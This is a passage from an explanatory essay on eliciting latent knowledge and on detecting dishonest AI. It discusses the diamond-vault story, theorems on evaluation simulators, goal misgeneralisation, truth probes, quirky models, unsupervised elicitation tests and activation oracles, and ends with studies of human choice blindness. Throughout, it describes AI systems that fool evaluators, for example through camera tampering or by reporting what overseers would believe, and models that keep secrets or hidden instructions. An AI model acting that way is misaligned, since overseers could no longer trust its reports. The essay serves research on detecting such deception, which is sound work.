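*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a rival with a story about a vault. An AI protects a diamond in the vault by operating many devices in sequences too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes what a camera has shown so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through possible plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

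A video can look good because the diamond is safe, or because the plan swaps the diamond for a fake or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The owners could install more cameras, but then the AI would be searching for plans that look good on all of them, and some of those plans might not keep the diamond safe.

The predictor must somehow use information about the tampering, or it couldn't predict what a tampered camera will show. Christiano and colleagues call information like this latent knowledge. They consider adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that can read the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is crude enough for them to spot, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

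To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables linked by probabilities, so that finding out the value of one changes how likely the values of others are. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space. A person's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

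A direct translator looks through the predictor's points until it finds the diamond, then sets the person's variable to match. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. They compare as follows:

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
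| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | No | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes" |

People can use cases like the quiet night and the open theft for training because they know the answers. They can't use the perfect fake, because they would label it wrongly and reward the simulator. The two reporters get the same score on every case that people label correctly.

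### Trying to train the translator

Christiano and colleagues then look for a training method that would produce the translator. They treat the search as a game between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who describes a possible situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter.

One of the builder's ideas is to get better labels. An operator runs the vault, tries to fool a human observer, and then supplies the correct answers. Suppose the camera has 100 security flaws and the operator exploits number 9. The observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the same wrong answer and is penalized. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a person who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter gets a perfect score, and it fails only when the vault's AI uses a trick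 that depends on physics no human knows.

The builder could also use AI assistants to teach people more physics so that they can label harder cases. But the breaker points out that teaching people everything the predictor has learned may take far more resources than training the predictor did. If so, people would still not understand some of its methods.

Another approach is to score the reporters differently even though they give the same answers. A human simulator must model how a person reasons about everything in the vault, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so penalising complicated reporters might favour the translator. But the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor, while the model of the person stays the same size. With a large enough predictor, the simulator could be simpler. A preference for simple rules, which worked well against quus, would then select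 the wrong reporter.

Christiano and colleagues had more hope for penalising slow reporters. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so a translator can look up the result, while a simulator has to work through a person's reasoning from the beginning. The breaker replies that this reasoning might be quick on the cases people can label. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some cleverly chosen set of training cases would slow the simulator enough for the penalty to favour the translator.

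In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited other people to propose methods for "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals, which earned $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. One winner, Sam Marks, proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly between similar events. A robber might slide a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second on the next attempt, then in a quarter of a second. By the tenth attempt, the screen moves into place between two frames of the video. A translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because they are almost the same event, but a simulator reports the diamond missing nine times and then reports it safe.

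To apply the penalty, developers need to know when two situations are nearly the same, and the obvious test is whether the predictor's internal states are close. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes what is stored, but the new sentence can describe a very different world. Even an accurate translator's answers would then jump between nearly identical internal states. The centre gave its prizes to proposals that escaped every counterexample it had listed at the time, and then described new counterexamples.

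These rules are severe, because the breaker wins with any plausible situation in which a proposal fails, however rare. The failure of so many proposals therefore means that nobody had found a method that works whatever the predictor is like. It is weak evidence about how often ordinary training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor has already done the hard part. They also saw no reason in 2021 to think the problem was insurmountable.

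### Two theorems about feedback

Friedl and colleagues stated the problem mathematically to prove results about whole classes of training methods. In their setting, an agent answers questions about its environment. An evaluator makes its best guess from what it can see, and the agent gets one point if its answer matches that guess. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible average score in every set of circumstances under consideration.

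Some of the results are encouraging. For example, a football referee might rely on a linesman's reports and earn a reward for every call that an infallible video review confirms. The referee's best policy is always to give the call they think most likely to be right. That policy is honest, even though the linesman will sometimes mislead them. Accurate feedback therefore rewards honesty without anyone needing to know what the referee is thinking.

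When the evaluator is fallible, by contrast, the kind of mistake it makes matters. Suppose the engineer in the code example labels one program in five wrongly, at random. A capable agent's best prediction of the label is still the truth, because the engineer is right four times out of five. Now suppose the engineer labels everything correctly except programs with a certain timing fault, and approves four out of five of those. An agent that recognises the fault will earn more points by calling those programs correct. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, as with the timing fault, the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

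Their theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The proof is short because capability is defined as earning the most points, and true answers sometimes earn fewer points than answers that match the evaluator's mistakes.

Real models fall short of that standard, so the conclusion is weaker in practice. If one training program in 1,000 had the timing fault, a perfect direct translator would score only 0.06 percentage points lower than a perfect simulator. Training might never be thorough enough for such a small difference to matter. But the difference always favours the simulator, and training harder on the same labels makes it more likely to matter.

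A second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to match the evaluator everywhere. In training, matching the evaluator earns the same points as telling the truth, so this agent does as well as any other, and an indifferent method may produce it. The agent will be wrong wherever the evaluator would be.

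### The runner that missed the coin

The same proof works for goals unrelated to honesty. Friedl and colleagues state the general version as a result about goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a well-known example in 2022. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end. They still avoided the obstacles, so they had kept their skill at the game. They had learned to go to the end of the level, where the reward had always been in training.

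The researchers found that the agents missed the coin less often if even a small share of the training levels had it in a random place. They could use this remedy because they knew which levels would distinguish the two goals and could see whether the character had touched the coin. In the code example, however, the engineer can't label the programs that would distinguish the two policies.

CoinRun shows that real training sometimes produces the wrong goal when two goals fit the training data, even when nobody intends it. It doesn't show how often this happens in language models. A language model starts with a great deal of information about what people mean, while a small network that learns a game from scratch has no prior information that coins matter.

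### Testing the premises

The theorem about faultless feedback assumes that the training method doesn't favor some solutions over others. Real methods do, because the network's design, its earlier training and the procedure that adjusts it all make some solutions much more likely. Hase and colleagues' easy-to-hard results suggest a bias in the right direction, while the agents in CoinRun showed one in the wrong direction. So the theorem doesn't apply to real methods, but anyone who rejects it for this reason still needs evidence about which way the bias goes on the task in question.

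Friedl and colleagues count a method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either of them. The premise and the conclusion are therefore both partly about the developers' ignorance. If developers can't exclude the simulator before training, they can't exclude it afterwards just because the model got everything right.

The theorem shows only that training may produce the simulator, and it would hold whether the chance were one in two or one in a million. A perfect training record therefore can't prove that a model is honest, though it may still be evidence that it is. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they count even a small chance of getting the simulator as failure. A company deciding whether to use a code checker would want to know how likely that outcome is.

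Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so that a question means the same thing to both. This leaves out the difficulty of translating between very different ways of thinking, which is the subject of much of the 2021 report. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the assumption fails, but this would hardly reassure developers, because a question could then concern something with no counterpart in the agent's model of the world. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer to such a question would even be.

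### Two models of the same patients

The argument so far has depended on not knowing a model's goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that a similar problem remains when the goal is known. In the paper, an observer knows the AI's goal and can assume that the AI makes the best decision according to its internal model of the world. The observer also knows that this internal model gives the right probabilities for the effects of each decision in a familiar environment. Bellot and colleagues call such an AI grounded. The observer doesn't know the rest of the internal model.

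In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Patients' blood pressure is also either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type. Then the AI starts seeing patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type, first in the original record and then, for patients on the second drug, according to two possible internal models.

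| Patient type | Blood pressure in the record | Works in the record | Works on the drug, model A | Works on the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
| 2 | 0 | 1 only | Neither | 0 only |
| 3 | 0 | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | 1 only | 0 only |

Both models reproduce the record exactly. In the record, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so an AI with either model would prefer treatment 1 for patients in general. If blood pressure is fixed at 1, model A predicts that treatment 1 will work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%, so an AI with model A still chooses treatment 1. Model B predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0, so an AI with model B switches to treatment 0.

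The models match for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They differ for types 2, 3 and 5, because the record contains no patients of those types with a blood pressure of 1. A million more patients from the same population would not help the observer, since they would include no such patients either.

### When the record does rule something out

Bellot and colleagues also worked out what the observer can conclude. In this simple case, let p be the share of patients whose blood pressure was 1 in the record. Let a be the share of all patients who had that blood pressure and would recover on treatment 1, and let b be the same for treatment 0. Once the drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1, the AI must expect treatment 1 to beat treatment 0 by at least

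a − b − (1 − p).

The record determines a and b. The last term is the worst case for everyone else, in which treatment 0 works for all of them and treatment 1 works for none. In the example this gives 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which is the difference in model B. Because the result is below zero, the observer can't rule out treatment 0. The same calculation with the treatments swapped gives −0.8, so the observer can't rule out treatment 1 either.

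A different record can give a positive result. Suppose that 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and that a is 0.7 and b is 0.4. Treatment 1 must then be better than treatment 0 by at least 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.2. The observer can be certain that the AI won't choose treatment 0 for patients on the drug, whatever its internal model, even if nobody has tested it on them. So an observer can establish something about a novel setting from a finite record if the new condition was common enough in that record. In this simple case, the condition must have applied to more than half of the patients, because a − b can't exceed p.

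The theorem also proves the converse, that whenever the record fails the test, two internal models fit it but lead to different choices. So an observer who makes no further assumptions can't do better by analysing the same record more cleverly. Records from several environments can narrow the range of possible models, as can knowledge of what causes what.

The observer's other advantages matter too. If the AI learns that something about patients' blood pressure has changed but nobody knows what, no record would rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI whose goal differs from the one the observer can measure. If the AI counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the medical measurement does, the lower limits fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, both limits fall to −1, the lowest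 possible value, and the record is useless for this purpose. An observer who can't exclude goal misgeneralisation is in much the same position.

For the code checker, the new condition is a fault that the engineer can't notice. If no training program contained such a fault, p is zero and the limit is −1, even for an observer who is sure of the model's goal. If a tenth of the programs contained one and somebody had labelled them all correctly, the limit would still be at most −0.8.

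These limits count every internal model that fits the record equally, including many that no realistic training process would produce. A doctor who moves to a new hospital also has experience that fits several theories of how the patients there will respond, but usually manages because some of those theories are much more likely than others. Developers could similarly judge which internal models are more likely if they knew which ones training tends to produce. They can't learn this from more answers to the same sorts of question, so they would have to study how training works or look inside the AI.

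## The case for evidence from inside the model

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, as the direct translator and the evaluation simulator do on the training programs in the code example. Developers can inspect every calculation a trained network makes. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should find out which calculation produces the label and treat that as evidence alongside the label.

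Philosophers were already arguing in the 1970s about whether an interpreter should look inside the person being interpreted. Davidson allowed his interpreter to use only the speaker's behaviour. Lewis replied in 1974 with a version that allowed every physical fact about the person, including the state of their brain, though he admitted that nobody could do this with a real person. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Lewis's version is more realistic for an AI system, because developers can know almost everything about what it is computing.

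Reading the model's answers more carefully may not substitute for evidence from inside it. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, imagine a user who asks what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the supervisor lacks the resources to look up the study, a true summary and a plausible invention earn the same reward, so the feedback can't teach the model to summarize the study when it exists and decline when it doesn't.

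Asking the model how sure it is didn't help either. Mason and Anand used a measure called AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In four families of open models, the models' stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. A measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next words, which users normally never see, reached 0.757. But this measure was misleading for citations, because the models produced invented ones with more certainty than real ones. So internal signals can carry information that the text lacks, but each signal needs its own evidence that it separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

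### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations to read off what the model represents. To build a probe for truth, researchers usually take four steps:

1. They collect statements that people have reliably labelled true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations from one layer at the end of the statement.
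3. They find a set of weights that makes the weighted sum of the activations high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. They fix the weights and test the probe on new statements.

The model itself doesn't change. In a common version, the probe's output is

p = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

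If the probe does well on new statements, the activations carry information about truth that a weighted sum can extract. In another study using probes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that probes could predict from its activations which squares held black or white pieces.

A probe for truth is underdetermined in the same way as the model, because the activations may also encode what people would call true, and the probe could detect that instead.

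### Looking for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to avoid this problem by using no human labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, so a probe for truth should give them opposite answers.

The method turns each question into a pair, such as "Is 7 + 5 equal to 12? Yes" and "Is 7 + 5 equal to 12? No", and records the activations for both. It then subtracts the average "yes" activations from every "yes" and the average "no" activations from every "no". Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be which word came last. Finally, it looks for weights that make the following quantity as small as possible over all the pairs:

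(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities for the two members of a pair. The first term is large when the probabilities don't add up to 1. The second is there because a probe that always answered one half would otherwise get a perfect score. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 costs 0.01, a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 costs 0.25, and a pair with 0.9 and 0.9 costs 1.45.

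This calculation doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so researchers need some labels, or another clue, to decide. A more serious problem is that other things besides truth reverse when someone negates a statement. An engineer who believes that a program works also rejects the claim that it doesn't, so a probe for the engineer's beliefs could satisfy the formula just as well as a probe for the truth.

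### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Experiments can help show whether probes follow the truth or something else. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to give answers that the models had the information to identify as wrong.

They made 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Each learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name Bob appeared. In the addition questions, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 14 = 47 true and 23 + 14 = 37 false.

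The researchers then trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name, where the truth and the model's answer were the same. A probe could succeed there by tracking either the truth or the model's answer. On prompts with Bob's name, the probes mostly still tracked the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts.

A harder test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. The best method still recovered 75% of the gap. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes that had learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for probes trained with correct answers on Alice's prompts.

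The choice of layer made a large difference, because probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. Developers could apply this rule without knowing the answers to any of Bob's questions.

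Contrast-consistent search did worse. It recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers used only Alice's easy questions and 15% when they used all the questions, even though its supposed advantage was that it could learn from unlabelled data. It was also sensitive to wording. For one model, varying the style of the questions reduced its recovery from 67% to about zero, while the best method with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

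These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to find a direct translator. The models kept information about the truth even when they gave false answers, and probes found it without any labelled examples of those answers. But each model needed the truth to answer Alice's questions, and had probably learned much of it before the researchers taught it Bob's mistakes. A model trained only to predict an engineer's verdict might be less likely to keep the truth in such an accessible form. Bob's mistakes also followed crude rules, and the researchers knew exactly when the models would make them.

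### Three harder tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier experiments made these methods look better than they are. The usual test data had three convenient properties: nothing stood out to the model more than truth did, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had a definite answer. Work that people can't check may have none of these properties.

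They assumed that developers have hard questions without labels and much easier questions with labels. They used the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, before the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant. The table lists the main methods they compared.

| Method | Labels used | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | None | Compares the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" |
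| Bootstrapped prompting | None | Puts examples in the prompt with the model's own labels, then repeats with its new labels |
| Contrast-consistent search | None | Looks for opposite answers to opposite statements |
| Principal component | None | Finds the direction in which opposite statements differ most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Easy questions | Trains a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger |
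| Combined probe | Easy questions | Uses the easy labels and contrast-consistent search together |
| Ensemble | None or easy questions | Adds up the scores of many probes, giving more weight to some than others |

The combined probe and the ensembles were the "two hopes" in the title. Canavan and colleagues also tried random probes, and they trained some probes and prompts with the correct answers to see what was achievable. They gave the methods without labels an advantage by taking whichever end of each probe's scale gave the better result to mean "true".

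To test what happens when something stands out more than truth, the researchers used school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the researchers instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed its tense, most stayed within 2. This is probably because a professor's opinion is much more prominent in the model's activations than punctuation or tense.

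They found the same problem in more natural data. One collection of political statements was labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the researchers asked whether the statements were accurate, every method except the ensembles of principal components gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. When they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the labels for toxicity at least about as well as those for explicitness.

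Results were less uniform in the tests with unbalanced data. If every solution in the training set is correct, every "yes" is true and every "no" is false. Subtracting the average "yes" and the average "no" should then remove much of the information about truth. As expected, contrast-consistent search and the principal component did much worse in this case. But they did as well as usual, or better, when every solution was incorrect. This surprised the researchers, because the same reasoning applies there.

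A more realistic version used sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had run on a computer. Some sequences secretly downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe got an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. This probe had an advantage because it never used the unbalanced data.

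To test the methods on questions without a definite answer, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the maths solutions and scores near the middle to the political claims. The researchers measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from variation among the maths scores. A method that put every political claim exactly in the middle could get 100%, and one that gave both kinds of question the same range of scores would get 50%. Every method that had no labels for the hard questions got less than 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths.

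The same team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct, and that some of the other methods had simply learned to distinguish maths from politics.

No method reliably did well on all three challenges, though combining methods and using ensembles sometimes helped. This limits how much the easy-to-hard results of Hase and colleagues can reassure developers, since their exam questions had no professor's opinion competing with the right answer. But statements about which number is larger are a very narrow set of easy examples. A much broader set might do better, although adding other easy data made little difference in an early trial. The models also answered without reasoning in writing first, and Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that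 retrain the model itself.

They warn most strongly that these failures can go unnoticed. Having the correct labels for accuracy let them discover that a method was tracking political leaning. Developers who use the same method because nobody can supply such labels would see only high-confidence scores.

### Many readings of the same network

Even a probe that passed all these tests would face a deeper objection. Logicians have known since Kurt Gödel's work around 1930 that any consistent set of sentences is true under some interpretation of its words. A network has an enormous number of internal states that an interpreter could attach words to. If the only requirement is that people's labelled answers come out true, the interpreter may be able to meet it by matching "fault" with something that has little to do with faults, and the problem of underdetermination would then arise again inside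 the model.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible interpretations of a very small network that had learned XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could look for one input being 1 while the other is 0.

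The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 circuits in it, meaning parts of the network that still gave all the right answers without the rest. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent readings, each of which assigns a logical operation to every neuron in the circuit. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. When the layer size increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

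Training a network to perform several operations at once reduced the number of possible readings, at least up to four operations. So varied tasks can narrow the range of readings, just as varied questions narrowed the range of meanings for Davidson's interpreter, although in this case more than one reading remained.

Researchers often try to choose between readings by intervening on the network. They run it on one input, replace part of its internal activity with activity from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used the proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory behind such tests, presents that theory as a way to avoid "just-so" stories about what a network does. But the small XOR network passed these tests perfectly for two different algorithms, and the researchers found 159 ways in total to locate the two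 algorithms' steps in the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the tests can become meaningless. To apply them, researchers need a map from the network's activity to the steps of the algorithm, and they usually allow only linear maps, which take weighted sums. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be as complicated as necessary, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task.

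The researchers also tested this in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm identifies the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched even language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The competence that seemed to be in the model came from the map.

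### Why simple readings still count

The results of Sutter and colleagues also suggest that a reading is more credible if it is simple and still works on cases that weren't used to construct it. When they allowed only linear maps, the match improved during training roughly as the model got better at the task. When they trained the flexible map on some names, it did badly on others. They too lean towards the linear reading, but say that they can't yet justify this formally.

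Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler readings doesn't always leave just one. They note that this may not matter if people want an explanation only to predict or control a system. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. All the readings of the small XOR network likewise agree on its four possible inputs. Developers of a code checker have a problem only if the readings that survive their tests disagree about how it will label subtle code.

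Interventions add evidence that a probe alone can't provide. Researchers found the pattern for a black piece on a particular Othello square and changed it to the pattern for a white piece. The network then chose moves that suited a white piece there. Chalmers considers this stronger evidence that the network represents the board, because the pattern affects what the network does as well as reflecting the state of the game.

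Developers could try something similar with a code checker. Suppose they had found one pattern for "this program has a fault" and another for "the engineer would notice a fault". They could run the model on a working program and switch on only the first pattern. A direct translator would change its answer to "incorrect", while a simulator would still answer "correct". This test wouldn't require anyone to judge a subtle program.

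To find the two patterns, though, the developers need programs for which the patterns differ. They could ask a specialist to plant faults that the engineer is likely to miss. A probe trained on those programs could separate real faults from noticeable ones, at least for the kinds of fault that specialists understand. The developers would still have to assume that the same pattern covers faults that nobody understands. That assumption is much more specific than trusting the model because of its good record, and they can test it by holding back some kinds of planted fault from the probe's training.

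Interventions can also work for some prompts and not others. Researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, the edited model didn't name the Eiffel Tower. An intervention that works for one way of asking may therefore have changed something narrower than the model's belief.

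### From a pattern to a belief

Even a correct reading of a pattern may not reveal what a model believes or wants. Chalmers distinguishes between concepts, propositions and attitudes. Propositions can be true or false, and attitudes are stances towards them, such as believing them or wanting them to be true. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a code checker with an active pattern for "this program has a fault" might be judging that the program has a fault, supposing so for the sake of argument, or planning to add one.

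Chalmers proposes a long-term goal called thought logging, in which another system would keep a running record of a model's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the record might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. Nobody would have to decide whether the program has a mind, because Chalmers includes any state that plays the role of a goal or a model of the world. By that standard, even a thermostat has a goal.

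To fill in such a record, people need a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers groups many existing theories around two ideas, information and use. A state represents cats in the first sense if it tends to occur when cats are present, and in the second if it leads to behaviour directed at cats. Probes rely on information, while interventions test use. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open. These limits are a good reason to want both kinds of evidence before concluding that a model represents what the engineer meant.

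Chalmers finds that current methods are a long way from a full record. An ordinary probe covers one proposition, chosen in advance, and needs examples already known to be true or false. It is also not obvious how to build a probe for goals. Researchers have made some progress with probes that find names and countries separately and then match them to recover facts like "Greg lives in Italy". A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences and may mention goals, but it often omits or misstates what produced the answer.

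A network's contents may not be enough, even in principle, to determine what its internal states are about. Many philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the clear liquid in the lakes isn't H₂O, though nobody there can tell the difference. When people there think about "water", they are thinking about a different substance. Likewise, a code checker's pattern for "meets the specification" might concern different requirements at different companies. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter relevant facts about the environment, or using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which are less specific about what the thought refers to but are often enough to predict behaviour.

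### Models that explain activations

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary English. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. Its roughly one million training examples included questions about the instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in guessing the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

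The researchers tested the oracles on models with secrets. Some of these models had learned to give hints about a word without saying it, and the oracle had to name the word from the activations. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, models followed hidden instructions that they wouldn't reveal, and the oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On three of the four main tests, the best oracles did at least as well as every earlier method, including those that only questioned the model. None of the oracles was trained on activations from the models with secrets.

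An oracle can therefore find things that a model doesn't say, without a separate probe for each one. But 21% is far too low to rely on a single answer. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train the oracles to express uncertainty, so a wrong answer can look just like a right one. The researchers could count the mistakes only because they had planted the secrets themselves.

An oracle also has the same problem as the reporter in the story of the guarded diamond. It learns to answer questions such as "is this statement true?" from examples that people can label, so it could learn to say what those people would believe. The word-guessing exercises avoid this problem because the original text supplies the right answer. But they teach the oracle to recover information about the text, and a program's text doesn't state whether it has a fault that nobody has noticed.

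## The case that human intent is itself partly unknown or unsettled

Even if developers could find out exactly what a model takes its users to want, they would still have to compare that with what the users do want. This is fairly easy for the engineer in the code example, who wants to know whether the code is correct. But people who ask for help with getting fitter or writing fair rules for a public park may not know exactly what they want.

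We may lack a complete account of what people meant for several reasons. People are sometimes wrong about why they chose something. A full record of what they do doesn't show which of their actions were mistakes. And some questions about what they meant have no answer yet, because nobody has had to decide them. A model would have to do something different in each case to be faithful to people's intent.

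### What people say about their reasons

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, the researchers set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

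In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words before answering unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of answers that matched the cue doubled from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever cited the word pairs as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or they liked the box.

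People also reported influences that didn't exist. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* and removed a description of a baby's messy crib from some of the copies. Removing it made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by considering what would plausibly cause such a choice, and that they get it right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. They admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life. (They add that their own guesses about what would influence people turned out no better than the participants' reports.)

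The stockings experiment can't show which shoppers the position influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to study individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they hadn't chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at once in only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. Counting every later sign of detection raised the figure to no more than 26%. People were no better at noticing the swap when the two faces looked quite different.

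Independent raters found that people explained choosing the swapped faces with as much detail, emotion and confidence as they did for the faces they had chosen. Some explanations fitted only the rejected face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked the dark hair of the woman they were shown instead. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

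Critics have suggested that people may notice the swap but say nothing. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested the critics' suggestion more thoroughly with 64 people and a computer instead of a card trick. In their first experiment, which used colour photographs, people reported 56% of the swaps at once. After learning about the manipulation, they correctly identified 84%. Of the ten people who reported nothing during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. People's pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they didn't report.

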